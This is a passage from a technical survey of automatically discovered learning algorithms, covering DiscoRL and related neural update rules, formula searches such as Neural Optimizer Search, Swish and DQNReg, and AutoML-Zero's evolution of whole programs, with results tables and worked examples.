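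The resulting algorithm, learned policy optimisation (LPO), beat PPO on most of the other simulated robot tasks, even though these used different hyperparameters. By contrast, the rules that Chalmers evolved on one task were barely better than chance elsewhere. LPO probably transferred because its search space was much narrower, with the rest of PPO fixed and only the ratio and advantage as inputs. A version without the warm start performed far worse, despite meta-training on several tasks with about 350 TPU accelerators. Lu and colleagues warn that LPO may have adapted to details of the PPO code they used. A two-line formula they derived from the network performs about as well as LPO.

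### DiscoRL

Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind returned to the broader aim of LPG with DiscoRL, using far more computation and much harder environments. They again had agents make predictions without a fixed meaning and used a network, called the meta-network, to determine how to update the agents.

A DiscoRL agent has five kinds of output, according to *Paper Notes: Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026). The policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action. The prediction vector $y$ depends on the observation, and the prediction vector $z$ depends on both the observation and a possible action. The search determines what these two vectors mean. People chose the meanings of the other two outputs, which are an estimate of each action's value and an auxiliary prediction about the policy.

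The meta-network processes short stretches of experience backwards, using the agent's outputs, the rewards and the ends of episodes. It then produces targets $\hat\pi$, $\hat y$ and $\hat z$, and the agent minimises its distance from them:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[L_{\text{aux}} + \sum_{x\,\in\,\{\pi,\,y,\,z\}} D(\hat x,\, x_\theta)\Big]$$

The sum covers the policy and the two free prediction vectors. For each, $D$ measures how far the agent's output is from its target, while $L_{\text{aux}}$ trains the two outputs with fixed meanings. The meta-network receives future predictions as inputs and can use them to set current targets, which makes bootstrapping possible without anyone writing it into the rule.

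The released version has a second recurrent network whose memory lasts for the agent's whole training run (Luo, 2026, *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*). The rule can therefore adapt during training while its weights stay fixed. It is still small by the standards of modern networks, with 754,778 weights according to *disco-103*, Asystemoffields's PyTorch version of the rule.

The meta-network starts with random weights, so at first it is a useless learning rule. A large population of agents then trains in parallel, each in its own environment and all with the same meta-network. The outer loop estimates how a change to the meta-network would affect the return $J$ of the agents it trains:

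$$\nabla_\phi J \approx \mathbb{E}\big[(\nabla_\phi\theta)\,(\nabla_\theta J)\big]$$

The first factor is how the rule's weights affect the agent's parameters, and the second is how those parameters affect the return. Averaging over the population favours changes that help in many environments. Oh and colleagues again differentiated through a window of agent updates, which at this scale required them to develop several memory-saving techniques.

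They ran the search twice. Disco57 used the 57 games of a standard Atari benchmark. Disco103 added ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and DMLab-30, a set of first-person tasks in three-dimensional worlds. *Paper Notes* gives the cost of each:

| Rule | Agents | TPU cores | Hours | Meta-training environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disco57 | 128 | 1,024 | 64 | Atari |
| Disco103 | 206 | 2,048 | 60 | Atari, ProcGen, DMLab-30 |

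Discovering Disco103 took about 123,000 core-hours, or 170 core-months, far less than the 4,000 TPU-months used to train VeLO. The best Atari rule appeared after about 600 million steps per game, equivalent to three ordinary full-length experiments on each game.

### Results on familiar and new environments

Disco57 scored 13.86 on Atari, higher than any published hand-designed rule, including MuZero, an algorithm that learns a model of a game and plans with it. This score is an average over the middle half of results, on a scale where a human reference score is 1. Oh and colleagues had used the same games in the search, so the result provides little evidence about meta-generalisation. ProcGen is a better test because it was not used in the search, and *Paper Notes* reports that Disco57 beat existing published methods there too.

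Oh and colleagues kept three environments out of the search for both rules: the survival game Crafter, the complex dungeon game NetHack, and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Disco57 was competitive on Crafter. It reached third place on the leaderboard of a 2021 NetHack competition without extra rewards or subtasks designed for the game. Disco103 matched Disco57 on Atari and beat it on all the other benchmarks. It reached human-level scores on Crafter and came close to MuZero's performance on Sokoban.

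Oh and colleagues also report that DiscoRL works for agents with many more parameters and much more data than those used in the search, whereas VeLO had failed to generalize to larger scales. They attribute the improvement from Disco57 to Disco103 to a larger and more varied set of environments, although Disco103 also used about twice as much computation.

All these environments are game-like, and agents choose from a fixed list of actions, so the results don't extend to robots that need continuous control. People also designed the agents' outputs, the form of the loss and the method of meta-training. Lehman (2025), in an independent commentary, credits much of the success to this search space, which was broad enough to include new rules but smooth enough for meta-gradients to work. The same design excludes radically different approaches to reinforcement learning. Lehman also doubts that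 a series of small improvements can keep producing new ideas, and suggests language models that write code as an alternative. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) has since used this approach.

### What the predictions and the memory do

LPG's predictions largely rediscovered value functions. DiscoRL agents already have a value estimate, and in Disco57 the free predictions came to carry different information, which is not yet fully understood. They often spiked shortly before large rewards and other important events. They also tracked the future entropy of the policy, which is high when the agent spreads its choices over many actions. They depended on different parts of the screen than the policy and the value estimate did. When researchers altered the predictions for later steps, the targets for earlier steps changed substantially,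 so the rule had learned to bootstrap from the predictions.

Luo studied the long-term memory in Disco103 by resetting it to zero after every update. The tests used Catch, a small game about catching a falling object, with all the rewards multiplied by a constant. With its memory intact, the rule trained good agents for constants from 0.001 to 1,000. With the memory reset, the rule succeeded only for constants from 1 to 1,000, so the memory evidently helps it work with very small rewards.

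Another experiment reversed the effects of the actions in Catch halfway through training. DQN, a standard hand-designed algorithm that learns the value of each action, recovered slightly better than Disco103 when Luo gave both the same size store of old experience. Disco103 had seemed to recover much faster in an earlier comparison, but DQN was then training on a larger store, most of it from before the change. In the same study, Disco103 lost at the Atari game Pong in all 30 runs. The first layer of the agent's network had stopped responding to test images, which suggests a problem with the agent or the set-up. It is unclear whether the rule itself was at fault.

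### Discovery on a small budget

*GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) tested whether DiscoRL's search procedure also works with little computation and without human-designed games. Its games are random neural networks. Each state is a list of 32 numbers, and one network computes the next state from the current state and the agent's action, which is one of four. Two more networks set the reward. Half of it depends on whether the agent picked the same action as a random strategy, and half on a random score for the next state. Gaspard kept only games in which a variant of DQN learned to beat simple fixed patterns of action, and chose 16 of these games for meta-training.

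The single search used 224.8 million steps and about 616 GPU-hours. Disco57 had needed about 34 billion steps to reach its best rule, although its agents had the harder job of learning from images. Gaspard then trained new agents for 4 million steps each on the 16 games, four more generated games and six games designed by people. GREMLIN beat its own untrained starting point on all 26, so random games can teach a rule something that carries over to human-designed ones. DQN was still ahead on most of the generated games and on all six others, where the average returns were:

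| Game | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

The averages combine runs with very different results. On Space Invaders, three of the five GREMLIN agents came close to DQN's average, while the other two did worse than agents trained with the untrained rule.

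Disco103 also scored lower than DQN on four of the six games. The agents were small networks that received the console's memory instead of images, and they trained for far fewer steps than the agents in DiscoRL's own Atari tests. Disco103's high scores with large agents and long runs evidently don't carry over to every small, short experiment. With only one search, Gaspard could not tell whether GREMLIN fell short because of the generated games or because meta-training was too brief.

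### Disco103 with a learning partner

In DiscoRL's meta-training, each agent learned alone in an environment with fixed rules. When two agents learn together, each one's environment changes as the other improves. In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li (2026) compared Disco103 on cooperative tasks with MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams, and OPEN, which keeps PPO's loss but learns the optimiser.

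One task was Overcooked, in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen and score by delivering soup. Teams trained with MAPPO scored 18.49, while teams trained with Disco103 scored 2.81. When Luo and Li paired the trained agents with ten unfamiliar partners, Disco103 agents scored 9.96 and MAPPO agents 2.99. MAPPO agents collided with or blocked their new partners 28% of the time, compared with 13% for Disco103 agents, from which Luo and Li conclude that the MAPPO teams had settled into rigid habits.

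But both kinds of agent did worse with the new partners than they had before training, by 3.4 points for Disco103 and 9.8 for MAPPO. About 95% of Disco103's score came from two of the ten partners, which followed a script for cooking and delivering soup. An untrained agent scored about 64 with these two partners, and a Disco103 agent scored 47. The scripted partners probably made and delivered most of the soup themselves, and Disco103 agents did better than MAPPO agents largely by getting in the way less. The result is weak evidence that Disco103 teaches agents to cooperate.

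In a navigation task where two agents must reach separate goals, Disco103 was far behind MAPPO after 131,000 steps. After a million steps, its return was slightly higher (1.83 against 1.74), but its teams completed the task only 68% of the time, compared with 95% for MAPPO. Disco103's agents were therefore often close to their goals without both reaching them.

Disco103's performance also depended heavily on how its partner learned. In a task where two agents fly together and one can shelter the other from the wind, Luo and Li compared partners that learned from shared experience with partners that learned in a separate copy of the environment. Disco103 teams performed much worse with separate learning, while MAPPO teams performed almost the same. Luo and Li point out that a search on single agents never had to account for how an agent's actions affect its partner's learning. *Discovering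 Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) describes a neural rule meta-trained for repeated games against other learners.

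## Searching for a formula for one part of training

Unlike an update rule stored as a network, a formula can be read and copied into other code. Older work found such formulas by keeping most of a hand-designed algorithm fixed and searching for one missing expression, such as the one that turns a gradient into a parameter change. The main searches below date from 1994 to 2021. Most of their results are now mainly of historical interest, but many current language models use one of them, the activation function Swish.

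### A rule for four neurons

Chalmers chose the terms of a formula in advance and evolved only their coefficients. *Use of genetic programming for the search of a new learning rule* (Bengio, Bengio and Cloutier, 1994) evolved the terms as well. According to Real and colleagues, the network in that paper had four neurons, and the formulas could add, subtract, multiply and divide.

The rule to beat was backpropagation. For a connection into an output neuron, it changes the weight by:

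$$\Delta w = \eta \, o \, e \, f'$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $o$ is the signal entering the connection, $e$ is the error of the neuron at the other end, and $f'$ is the slope of that neuron's activation function. Radi and Poli, in *Evolutionary Discovery of Learning Rules for Feedforward Neural Networks*, point out that Bengio and colleagues gave their search exactly $o$, $e$ and $f'$ to work with, which biased it strongly towards rules like backpropagation.

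The best evolved rule outperformed backpropagation on the chosen tasks. W. Langdon's bibliography entry for the paper describes the rule as similar to backpropagation, but with the slope cubed. The slope of a sigmoid neuron is 0.25 when its output is 0.5, and 0.09 when its output is 0.9. For equal errors, backpropagation therefore changes the connections of the neuron at 0.5 2.8 times as much as those of the neuron at 0.9. Cubing the slope raises that ratio to 21.

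Radi and Poli object that Bengio and colleagues tested the rule only on a very specific problem. Their own search allowed different formulas for the output layer and the hidden layers. It used networks whose neurons' output jumps from 0 to 1, which backpropagation can't train because the slope is zero almost everywhere. Each run evolved 2,000 to 5,000 formulas for 30 to 100 generations and took ten days of computing time on average. Networks trained with the best rule learned all five test problems in each of 20 attempts, but the problems were tiny, and Radi and Poli left open whether the rule was general.

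### Neural Optimizer Search

Bello, Zoph and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Optimizer Search with Reinforcement Learning*, moved this kind of search to modern networks. They searched for an optimiser of the form:

$$\Delta w = \lambda \; b\big(u_1(op_1),\, u_2(op_2)\big)$$

The training code subtracts $\Delta w$ from the parameter, and $\lambda$ is the learning rate. The operands $op_1$ and $op_2$ come from a fixed list that includes the gradient $g$, its square and cube, the running averages $\hat m$ and $\hat v$ that AdamW also uses, the signs of $g$ and $\hat m$, small multiples of the parameter, and random noise. The list also contains the complete updates of Adam and RMSProp, another standard optimiser. The functions $u_1$ and $u_2$ each change one operand, for example by taking its square root or clipping it to a small range. The function $b$ combines the two results by addition, multiplication,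 division or another operation.

Adam fits this form because it leaves $\hat m$ unchanged, takes the square root of $\hat v$, and divides the first by the second. The result of one expression can also be an operand in the next, which allows larger trees of up to four chained expressions.

A controller, a small LSTM, writes each candidate as a string by choosing two operands, two functions and a way to combine them. Each choice is random, with probabilities that depend on the earlier choices. The evaluator then uses the candidate to train a network with two convolutional layers on CIFAR-10 images. It tries seven learning rates for one pass each over 10,000 images, then trains for five passes with the best rate. The network's accuracy on 5,000 held-out images is the controller's reward. PPO then updates the controller to make choices that led to high rewards more likely.

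Scoring a candidate took less than ten minutes, and a search on 100 processors usually converged within a day. At ten minutes each, 100 processors can score 14,400 candidates a day. Bello and colleagues found the full list of operands and functions too large to work with, so each search used a subset, which left between $10^6$ and $10^{11}$ possible rules. Because the operands already included good updates, a candidate could be one or two choices away from a working optimiser. Real and colleagues found that in the much wider space of AutoML-Zero, good algorithms for even a trivial task can be as rare as one in $10^{12}$.

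### PowerSign and AddSign

Many of the controller's formulas contained $\text{sign}(g)\,\text{sign}(m)$. This product is $+1$ when the current gradient and the running average have the same sign, and $-1$ when their signs differ. Bello and colleagues picked out two families of rules built on it, whose basic versions are:

$$\text{PowerSign:}\quad \Delta w = \lambda\, e^{\,\text{sign}(g)\,\text{sign}(m)}\, g \qquad\quad \text{AddSign:}\quad \Delta w = \lambda\,\big(1 + \text{sign}(g)\,\text{sign}(m)\big)\, g$$

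PowerSign multiplies the ordinary step by about 2.72 when the gradient and its running average have the same sign, and by about 0.37 when their signs differ. AddSign doubles the step in the first case and cancels it in the second.

In the one-parameter example from the first section, the gradient at $w = 1$ is $-16$, and gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.05 moves $w$ to 1.8. The running average after this first gradient is $0.1 \times (-16) = -1.6$, so the signs agree. PowerSign moves $w$ to $1 + 0.05 \times 2.72 \times 16 \approx 3.17$, and AddSign moves it to $1 + 0.05 \times 2 \times 16 = 2.6$. PowerSign has overshot the correct value, which is 3. Its next gradient is $+1.40$, but the running average is still negative, at $-1.30$, so PowerSign takes a reduced step, to 3.15. In the same position, AddSign would not change $w$ until the running average became positive.

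Some versions multiply the sign product by a factor that varies during training. If the factor falls to zero, the rule becomes plain gradient descent. Bello and colleagues tested several versions on an image network with 9 million parameters. Without a learning rate schedule, the best version of AddSign reached 94.3% accuracy, and the best of the four standard optimisers reached 92.3%. When every optimiser used a cosine schedule, plain gradient descent reached 95.3%, and the new rules reached between 95.1% and 95.3%. Much of the new rules' earlier advantage therefore seems to have come from the decay built into the formula, which an ordinary schedule also provides.

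The results on other tasks were mixed. On ImageNet, PowerSign raised the accuracy of a small network from 73.5% with RMSProp to 73.9%. On English-to-German translation, it scored 25.0 on the standard BLEU measure, against 24.5 for Adam. Adam did better on a small language-modelling task, with a perplexity (lower is better) of 63.3 against 64.8 for PowerSign. Bello and colleagues note that the settings for both language tasks had been chosen with Adam, which may have put the new rules at a disadvantage. The new rules store only one running average per parameter, while Adam stores two.

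Neither rule replaced Adam, but later research used both. For example, *Optimizer Amalgamation* (2022) used six optimisers, including these two, to train a learned one.

### What the fixed parts rule out

Written as code, the search had control of only the last line:

```
m = 0.9 * m + 0.1 * g               # fixed
v = 0.999 * v + 0.001 * g * g       # fixed
w = w - lr * formula(g, m, v, w)    # searched
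```

A formula can use momentum, the running average in `m`, in many ways, but it can't change the constant 0.9 or store anything else in `m`. Its intermediate results are also lost at the end of each step, so it can't create a new kind of memory. More computation therefore would not have led this search to a better way of tracking momentum. Chen and colleagues argue that such restrictions kept earlier formula searches from matching the best optimisers. Lion, the optimiser found by their own program search, depends on a change to how momentum is tracked.

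### Swish and the activation function

A similar search can find a formula for part of the model instead of the optimiser. Ramachandran, Zoph and Le (2017), in *Searching for Activation Functions*, looked for a replacement for ReLU, which outputs its input $x$ if $x$ is positive and zero otherwise. They used the same kind of expression, with $x$ as the only starting operand. Their full lists had 25 functions of one number and 10 ways to combine two, so there were at most $25 \times 25 \times 10 = 6{,}250$ single expressions, few enough to try them all. For chains of expressions, with about $10^{12}$ possibilities, they used a controller like the one in Neural Optimizer Search.

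They scored each candidate by training a small image network for 10,000 steps on CIFAR-10. Complicated functions consistently did worse than simple ones. Ramachandran and colleagues then put eight of the best new functions into three larger networks, and six worked well. One of the failures, $x\,(\sinh^{-1}x)^2$, reached only 52.8% on CIFAR-100 in a network where ReLU reached 74.2%. They chose to study the following function in detail, and named it Swish:

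$$\text{Swish}(x) = x \cdot \sigma(\beta x), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The number $\beta$ can be a constant or a trained parameter. With $\beta = 1$, an input of 2 gives about 1.76 and an input of $-1$ gives about $-0.27$. At $\beta = 0$ the function is the straight line $x/2$, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches ReLU. Swish beat ReLU on all nine types of model in the comparison. Ramachandran and colleagues report that it raised ImageNet accuracy by 0.9 percentage points on a small mobile network and by 0.6 on a larger one.

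The search had partly rediscovered a human design. Ramachandran and colleagues acknowledge that Swish with $\beta = 1$ is identical to a function that Elfwing and colleagues had proposed for reinforcement learning in 2017. Current language models use that version, also called SiLU. *Confidence-Adaptive SwiGLU for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) notes that these models typically fix $\beta$ at 1 instead of training it.

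Swish reached language models through another human design. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) introduced SwiGLU, a layer that multiplies two transformations of its input after passing one of them through Swish:

$$\text{SwiGLU}(x) = \text{Swish}(xW) \otimes xV$$

$W$ and $V$ are weight matrices, and $\otimes$ multiplies matching entries, so the Swish side gates the other. *Prox* (2026) calls SwiGLU the most widely adopted gated unit in modern language models and lists Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral as examples.

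A comparison of Transformers, the standard architecture for language models, helps to separate the effects of Swish and the gate. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) gives these final training losses for models of equal size:

| Activation | Without a gate | With a gate |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.865 | 1.832 |
| Swish | 1.865 | 1.806 |
| GELU | 1.863 | 1.807 |

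Swish on its own did no better than ReLU. It helped inside a gate, but so did GELU, a similar hand-designed function. Language models would probably be nearly as good without the search.

Researchers are still searching for activation functions. *Mining Generalizable Activation Functions* (2026) used AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to code. Starting from ReLU, the system usually rediscovered simple functions such as GELU before it produced more elaborate ones.

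### Loss formulas for reinforcement learning

Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues (2021), in *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, searched for the loss of an agent that, like DQN, estimates the value $Q(s,a)$ of each action $a$ in a state $s$. DQN compares this estimate with a target $Y$ and minimises the square of the difference $\delta$:

$$Y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\text{targ}}(s', a') \qquad \delta = Q(s,a) - Y \qquad L_{\text{DQN}} = \delta^2$$

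Here $r$ is the reward, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $s'$ is the next state, and $Q_{\text{targ}}$ is an older copy of the agent's estimates. In the previous section's example, the estimate is 7 and the target is 9, so the loss is 4. This kind of bootstrapping is called temporal-difference learning.

The search represented each loss as a graph of up to 20 operations. Every input and output had a type, such as a state, an action or a number, which excluded meaningless combinations and let the same loss work in different environments. Each mutation replaced one operation with a random one. Evolution ran with a population of 300 on 300 processors for about 72 hours and covered about 20,000 programs.

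Two shortcuts saved computation. The search compared each new program's outputs on ten random inputs with those of earlier programs, and reused the old score if they matched. By the end, about 70% of new programs were such duplicates. The rest first had to train an agent on CartPole, a task that takes little computation, in which the agent balances a pole on a cart. About 40% of them failed, so about 18% of new programs went on to environments that needed more computation.

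The search started from random programs and rediscovered the DQN loss when the training environments were CartPole and a moon-landing task. With CartPole alone, it found the same formula without the discount factor. Both losses reached the maximum score on their own training tasks, so this flaw could not be detected from the fitness score. Chalmers's experiments had the same problem when the set of tasks was too narrow.

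In a set-up with five environments, a warm start from DQN gave a final score 40% higher than a random start. Two searches that began from DQN produced the losses that Co-Reyes and colleagues studied most closely. The simpler one is DQNReg:

$$L_{\text{DQNReg}} = \delta^2 + 0.1\,Q(s,a)$$

The extra term pushes every value estimate down. In the example above, the loss becomes $4 + 0.7 = 4.7$. For a fixed target, the loss is lowest when the estimate is 0.05 below it. Targets contain later estimates, so these shortfalls add up, and with a discount factor of 0.9 they can reach 0.5. This counters DQN's known tendency to overestimate, which arises because its target uses the highest of several uncertain estimates, and the highest is often too high by chance. In tests against known correct values, DQN often overestimated, while DQNReg stayed well below the correct value.

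DQNClipped applies the downward push only some of the time:

$$L_{\text{DQNClipped}} = \max\big[Q(s,a),\ \delta^2 + Y\big] + \max\big[\delta,\ \gamma\,(\max_{a'} Q_{\text{targ}}(s',a'))^2\big]$$

When $\delta$ is between 0 and 1, the estimate is slightly too high and $Q(s,a)$ is larger than $\delta^2 + Y$, so the first part of the loss lowers the estimate directly. For most of training, about 95% of updates were the same as DQN's.

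On almost all the small control tasks and grid worlds, including ones not used in the search, DQNReg matched or beat both DQN and Double DQN, which was designed by hand to reduce overestimation. It also had the highest score on all four Atari games tested. On Road Runner it scored 65,516, compared with 44,127 for the best of three hand-designed algorithms. But Co-Reyes and colleagues took the other algorithms' scores from earlier papers instead of rerunning the algorithms, and four games are a small sample.

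The raw formulas needed some simplifying by hand. One of the top programs was $\delta^2 + 0.1\,Q(s,a) - \gamma + \max_{a'} Q_{\text{targ}}(s',a')$, whose last two terms have no effect on training because they don't contain the agent's current parameters. Removing them leaves DQNReg. Four of ten repeated searches reached the highest fitness. Two of these found DQNReg, and the other two found formulas that were harder to interpret.

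The search covered only agents that choose from a fixed list of actions by estimating values, and the best losses it found were close to DQN's. It rediscovered temporal-difference learning, which is still widely used but predates the search. DQNReg has not replaced DQN as the usual baseline, and Luo and Gaspard both used DQN to evaluate the neural rules in the previous section.

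## AutoML-Zero and the evolution of whole learning algorithms

The formula searches found one part of an algorithm that people had otherwise designed, whereas AutoML-Zero starts from an empty program. Real and colleagues gave it no neural network, gradient or update rule, so the search had to find the model, its starting values and its learning method together.

### Three functions and a small memory

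Every candidate is a program with three functions. `Setup` runs once, before training, and prepares the memory. `Predict` runs on each example and calculates a prediction. `Learn` runs after `Predict` on each training example, when the correct answer is available, and can change anything in the memory.

The memory consists of numbered slots for scalars, or single values (`s0`, `s1` and so on), vectors (`v0`, `v1`) and matrices (`m0`, `m1`). The largest searches allowed 8 scalars, 14 vectors and 3 matrices. Every vector has as many entries as the input, and every matrix is square with the same width. The evaluator writes the input into `v0` and the correct answer into `s0`, and it reads the prediction from `s1`. A program can use the other slots for anything, such as weights or a learning rate.

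Each line of a program applies one operation to some slots and writes the result to another. Real and colleagues chose 65 operations that people typically learn by the end of high school. They cover arithmetic, trigonometry, exponentials, vectors and matrices, averages and random numbers, but not derivatives or machine learning concepts. ReLU, for example, is not on the list, but a program can build it by taking the maximum of a vector and an empty slot, which contains zeros.

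The evaluator runs a program as follows:

```
set every memory slot to zero
Setup()
for each training example (x, y):
    v0 = x
    Predict()
    s1 = normalise(s1)
    s0 = y
    Learn()
for each validation example (x, y):
    v0 = x
    Predict()
    s1 = normalise(s1)
    compare s1 with y
```

On tasks with two classes, the normalising step turns `s1` into a probability. The memory carries over from one example to the next, so whatever `Learn` writes during training can affect predictions in validation. A program's fitness is its median accuracy over several tasks.

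### Regularised evolution

AutoML-Zero's search method comes from *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018), which evolved network structures. It is the evolutionary cycle described in the first section, in which each new candidate replaces the oldest. A typical population in AutoML-Zero has 100 programs, all empty at first. Each parent is the best of ten programs picked at random, and one copy in ten is not mutated.

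Older methods removed the worst candidate instead of the oldest. Fitness depends partly on luck, so a candidate with one lucky score could stay in the population for the whole search and produce many descendants. When every candidate is removed after a short time, a design can survive only through its copies, and each copy must score well too. This explanation is a conjecture, but removing the oldest also worked better on an artificial problem whose only difficulty was noisy scores.

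AutoML-Zero chooses among three mutations with equal probability. The first inserts a random line or removes an existing one, with removal twice as likely so that programs don't grow needlessly. The second replaces every line in one of the three functions with random lines. The third changes a single argument, for example turning `m1 = s2 * m2` into `m1 = s7 * m2`. If the argument is a constant, the mutation multiplies it by a random number between 0.5 and 2 and flips its sign one time in ten.

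### What made the search affordable

Real and colleagues could test between 2,000 and 10,000 programs per second on one processor core. At the lower speed, 10,000 cores would test more than eight trillion programs in five days, the usual length of a search.

Real and colleagues saved compute mainly by using tiny tasks. An image in the CIFAR-10 dataset consists of 3,072 numbers. They multiplied each image by a random matrix to reduce it to between 8 and 256 numbers, and each task was to distinguish only two of the ten classes. They made 4,500 tasks by using 100 random matrices for each of the 45 pairs of classes.

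AutoML-Zero also reused the scores of equivalent programs, as Co-Reyes and colleagues later did for loss formulas. Many mutations have no effect, such as a new line that writes to a slot the program never reads. Before a full evaluation, the system runs each program for ten training steps and ten validation steps on fixed examples and turns the 20 predictions into a single number, or fingerprint. If the fingerprint matches one in a table of the last 100,000 results, the system reuses that score. This functional equivalence checking made the search four times as fast. Duplicates stay in the population because two programs that behave identically now may behave differently after another mutation.

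In *Unified Functional Hashing in Automatic Machine Learning*, Gillard, Jonany and colleagues (2023) extended the fingerprint technique to other searches. They reset the random number generator before every fingerprint, because two identical programs that use random numbers could otherwise appear different. Unlike the AutoML-Zero experiments on the technique, theirs compared searches with and without it at equal compute and retested the winners on new data. Fingerprints sped up AutoML-Zero, architecture search and the search for reinforcement learning losses by Co-Reyes and colleagues, and the final results were at least as good.

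Reusing scores may weaken the protection that regularised evolution is supposed to give, because an unchanged copy inherits its parent's score even if that score was lucky. Gillard and colleagues guarantee that the technique leaves the course of evolution unchanged only if scores contain no noise, programs run one at a time and no two different programs share a fingerprint.

Early stopping made the system a further five times faster. The system abandons a program whose accuracy falls below a threshold, which rises as the population improves. It also stops programs that produce infinite values or take more than four times as long as a plain neural network.

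Each core evolves its own population. In a process called migration, it occasionally sends half of that population to a central server and receives programs from all the other cores in return. In the main searches, half of the cores also worked on handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset to keep the programs diverse.

Real and colleagues added these techniques one by one in a simplified search with 1,000 processes, and repeated each version 30 times. They tested the best program from each run on new CIFAR-10 tasks, where a plain network scored 75.0%:

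| Version of the search | Average accuracy of best program | Runs that beat the network |
|---|---|---|
| Basic evolution | 70.3% | 0% |
| With migration | 70.7% | 0% |
| With equivalence checking as well | 72.4% | 13% |
| With half the cores on MNIST as well | 72.9% | 27% |
| With early stopping as well | 73.8% | 53% |

The amount of computation also mattered. With all four additions, 10% of runs beat the network when Real and colleagues used 100 processes, but none did when they used ten.

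### Evolution against random search

On linear regression, where about one random program in ten million succeeds, evolution had a fivefold advantage over random search. This is a low estimate because Real and colleagues counted at most one success per run, in case several winners were copies of each other. They report that evolution can be tens of thousands of times faster than random search. When the data came from a nonlinear function, random search found nothing.

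Evolution does better than random search because partial solutions already score well and can be improved step by step, while random search has to produce all the necessary lines at once. In a typical run on images, the first useful programs were linear models with fixed weights, and later programs adjusted the weights during training. One early example divided the prediction by 1.3 before subtracting it from the correct answer, so a perfect prediction of 1 still left an error of 0.23. Such a program is flawed but much better than nothing, and a small mutation can improve it.

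### The rediscovered neural network

To test whether the search could find a neural network, Real and colleagues used two-layer networks with random weights and eight inputs to generate the correct answers. They gave the search only the operations that such a network needs and fixed the number of lines in each function.

When the search used one task, evolution copied the weights of that task's network into the program as constants, which is an extreme case of meta-overfitting. With 100 tasks, each with different weights, no set of constants could work. Evolution then produced a program that learns the weights:

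```
def Setup():
    m1 = gaussian(-1e-10, 9e-09)   # first-layer weights
    s3 = 4.1                       # learning rate
    v4 = gaussian(-0.033, 0.01)    # second-layer weights

def Predict():                     # v0 is the input
    v6 = dot(m1, v0)
    v7 = maximum(0, v6)            # ReLU
    s1 = dot(v7, v4)               # prediction

def Learn():                       # s0 is the correct answer
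    v3 = heaviside(v6, 1.0)        # on/off mask
    s1 = s0 - s1                   # error
    s2 = s1 * s3
    v2 = s2 * v3                   # change to second layer
    v3 = v2 * v4
    m0 = outer(v3, v0)             # change to first layer
    m1 = m1 + m0
    v4 = v2 + v4
```

The `heaviside` operation gives 1 for each positive entry and 0 for each negative entry, so the resulting mask records which hidden units were on. The `outer` operation multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of another to make a matrix.

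We can trace one training example through a smaller version with two inputs and two hidden units. The input is $(1, 2)$ and the correct answer is 3. The first-layer weights are $(1, 0.5)$ for one hidden unit and $(0.5, -0.5)$ for the other, and the second-layer weights are $(0.5, 0.3)$. We use a learning rate of 0.1 because the evolved value of 4.1 would overshoot badly from these weights.

| Line | Result |
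|---|---|
| `v6 = dot(m1, v0)` | $(2, -0.5)$ |
| `v7 = maximum(0, v6)` | $(2, 0)$ |
| `s1 = dot(v7, v4)` | $2 \times 0.5 + 0 \times 0.3 = 1$ |
| `v3 = heaviside(v6, 1.0)` | $(1, 0)$ |
| `s1 = s0 - s1` | $3 - 1 = 2$ |
| `s2 = s1 * s3` | $2 \times 0.1 = 0.2$ |
| `v2 = s2 * v3` | $(0.2, 0)$ |
| `v3 = v2 * v4` | $(0.1, 0)$ |
| `m0 = outer(v3, v0)` | rows $(0.1, 0.2)$ and $(0, 0)$ |
| `m1 = m1 + m0` | rows $(1.1, 0.7)$ and $(0.5, -0.5)$ |
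| `v4 = v2 + v4` | $(0.7, 0.3)$ |

With the new weights, the program predicts $2.5 \times 0.7 = 1.75$ for the same input, which is closer to 3 than its first prediction of 1.

The change to the first layer is exactly what backpropagation gives for half the squared error. The change to the second layer is not. The exact rule multiplies the error by each hidden unit's activation, which is in `v7`, while the evolved program multiplies it by the mask:

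$$\text{exact: } 0.2 \times (2, 0) = (0.4, 0) \qquad\quad \text{evolved: } 0.2 \times (1, 0) = (0.2, 0)$$

Activations are positive wherever the mask is 1, so the evolved rule always moves each weight in the right direction, but by the wrong amount. For an activation of 0.01, the step would be 100 times too large. This may help at the start of training, when the first-layer weights are around a hundred-millionth, so the activations are tiny and the exact rule would hardly change the second layer. Real and colleagues describe the program as backpropagation by gradient descent and, in their code comments, mark the second-layer change as approximate.

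### Starting from nothing on CIFAR-10

The network experiment was biased towards a known answer, since both the data and the operations came from neural networks. For the main experiments, Real and colleagues used the small image tasks and made almost all the operations available. They ran 20 searches, each starting from empty programs, and tested the best program from each on pairs of classes that the search had not used. In 13 of the 20 searches, the best program beat a two-layer network trained by gradient descent.

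They took the best program overall and trained it on full-size images, still with two classes at a time. They first had to retune its three constants. They also tuned a two-layer network and logistic regression, a standard linear method, and gave each the same amount of computation as the discovery and tuning of the evolved algorithm. They then repeated the comparison on three other datasets:

| Dataset | Evolved algorithm | Two-layer network | Logistic regression |
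|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.06% | 82.22% | 77.65% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 88.12% | 85.14% | 59.58% |
| ImageNet (shrunken images) | 80.78% | 78.44% | 76.44% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 98.60% | 98.21% | 97.90% |

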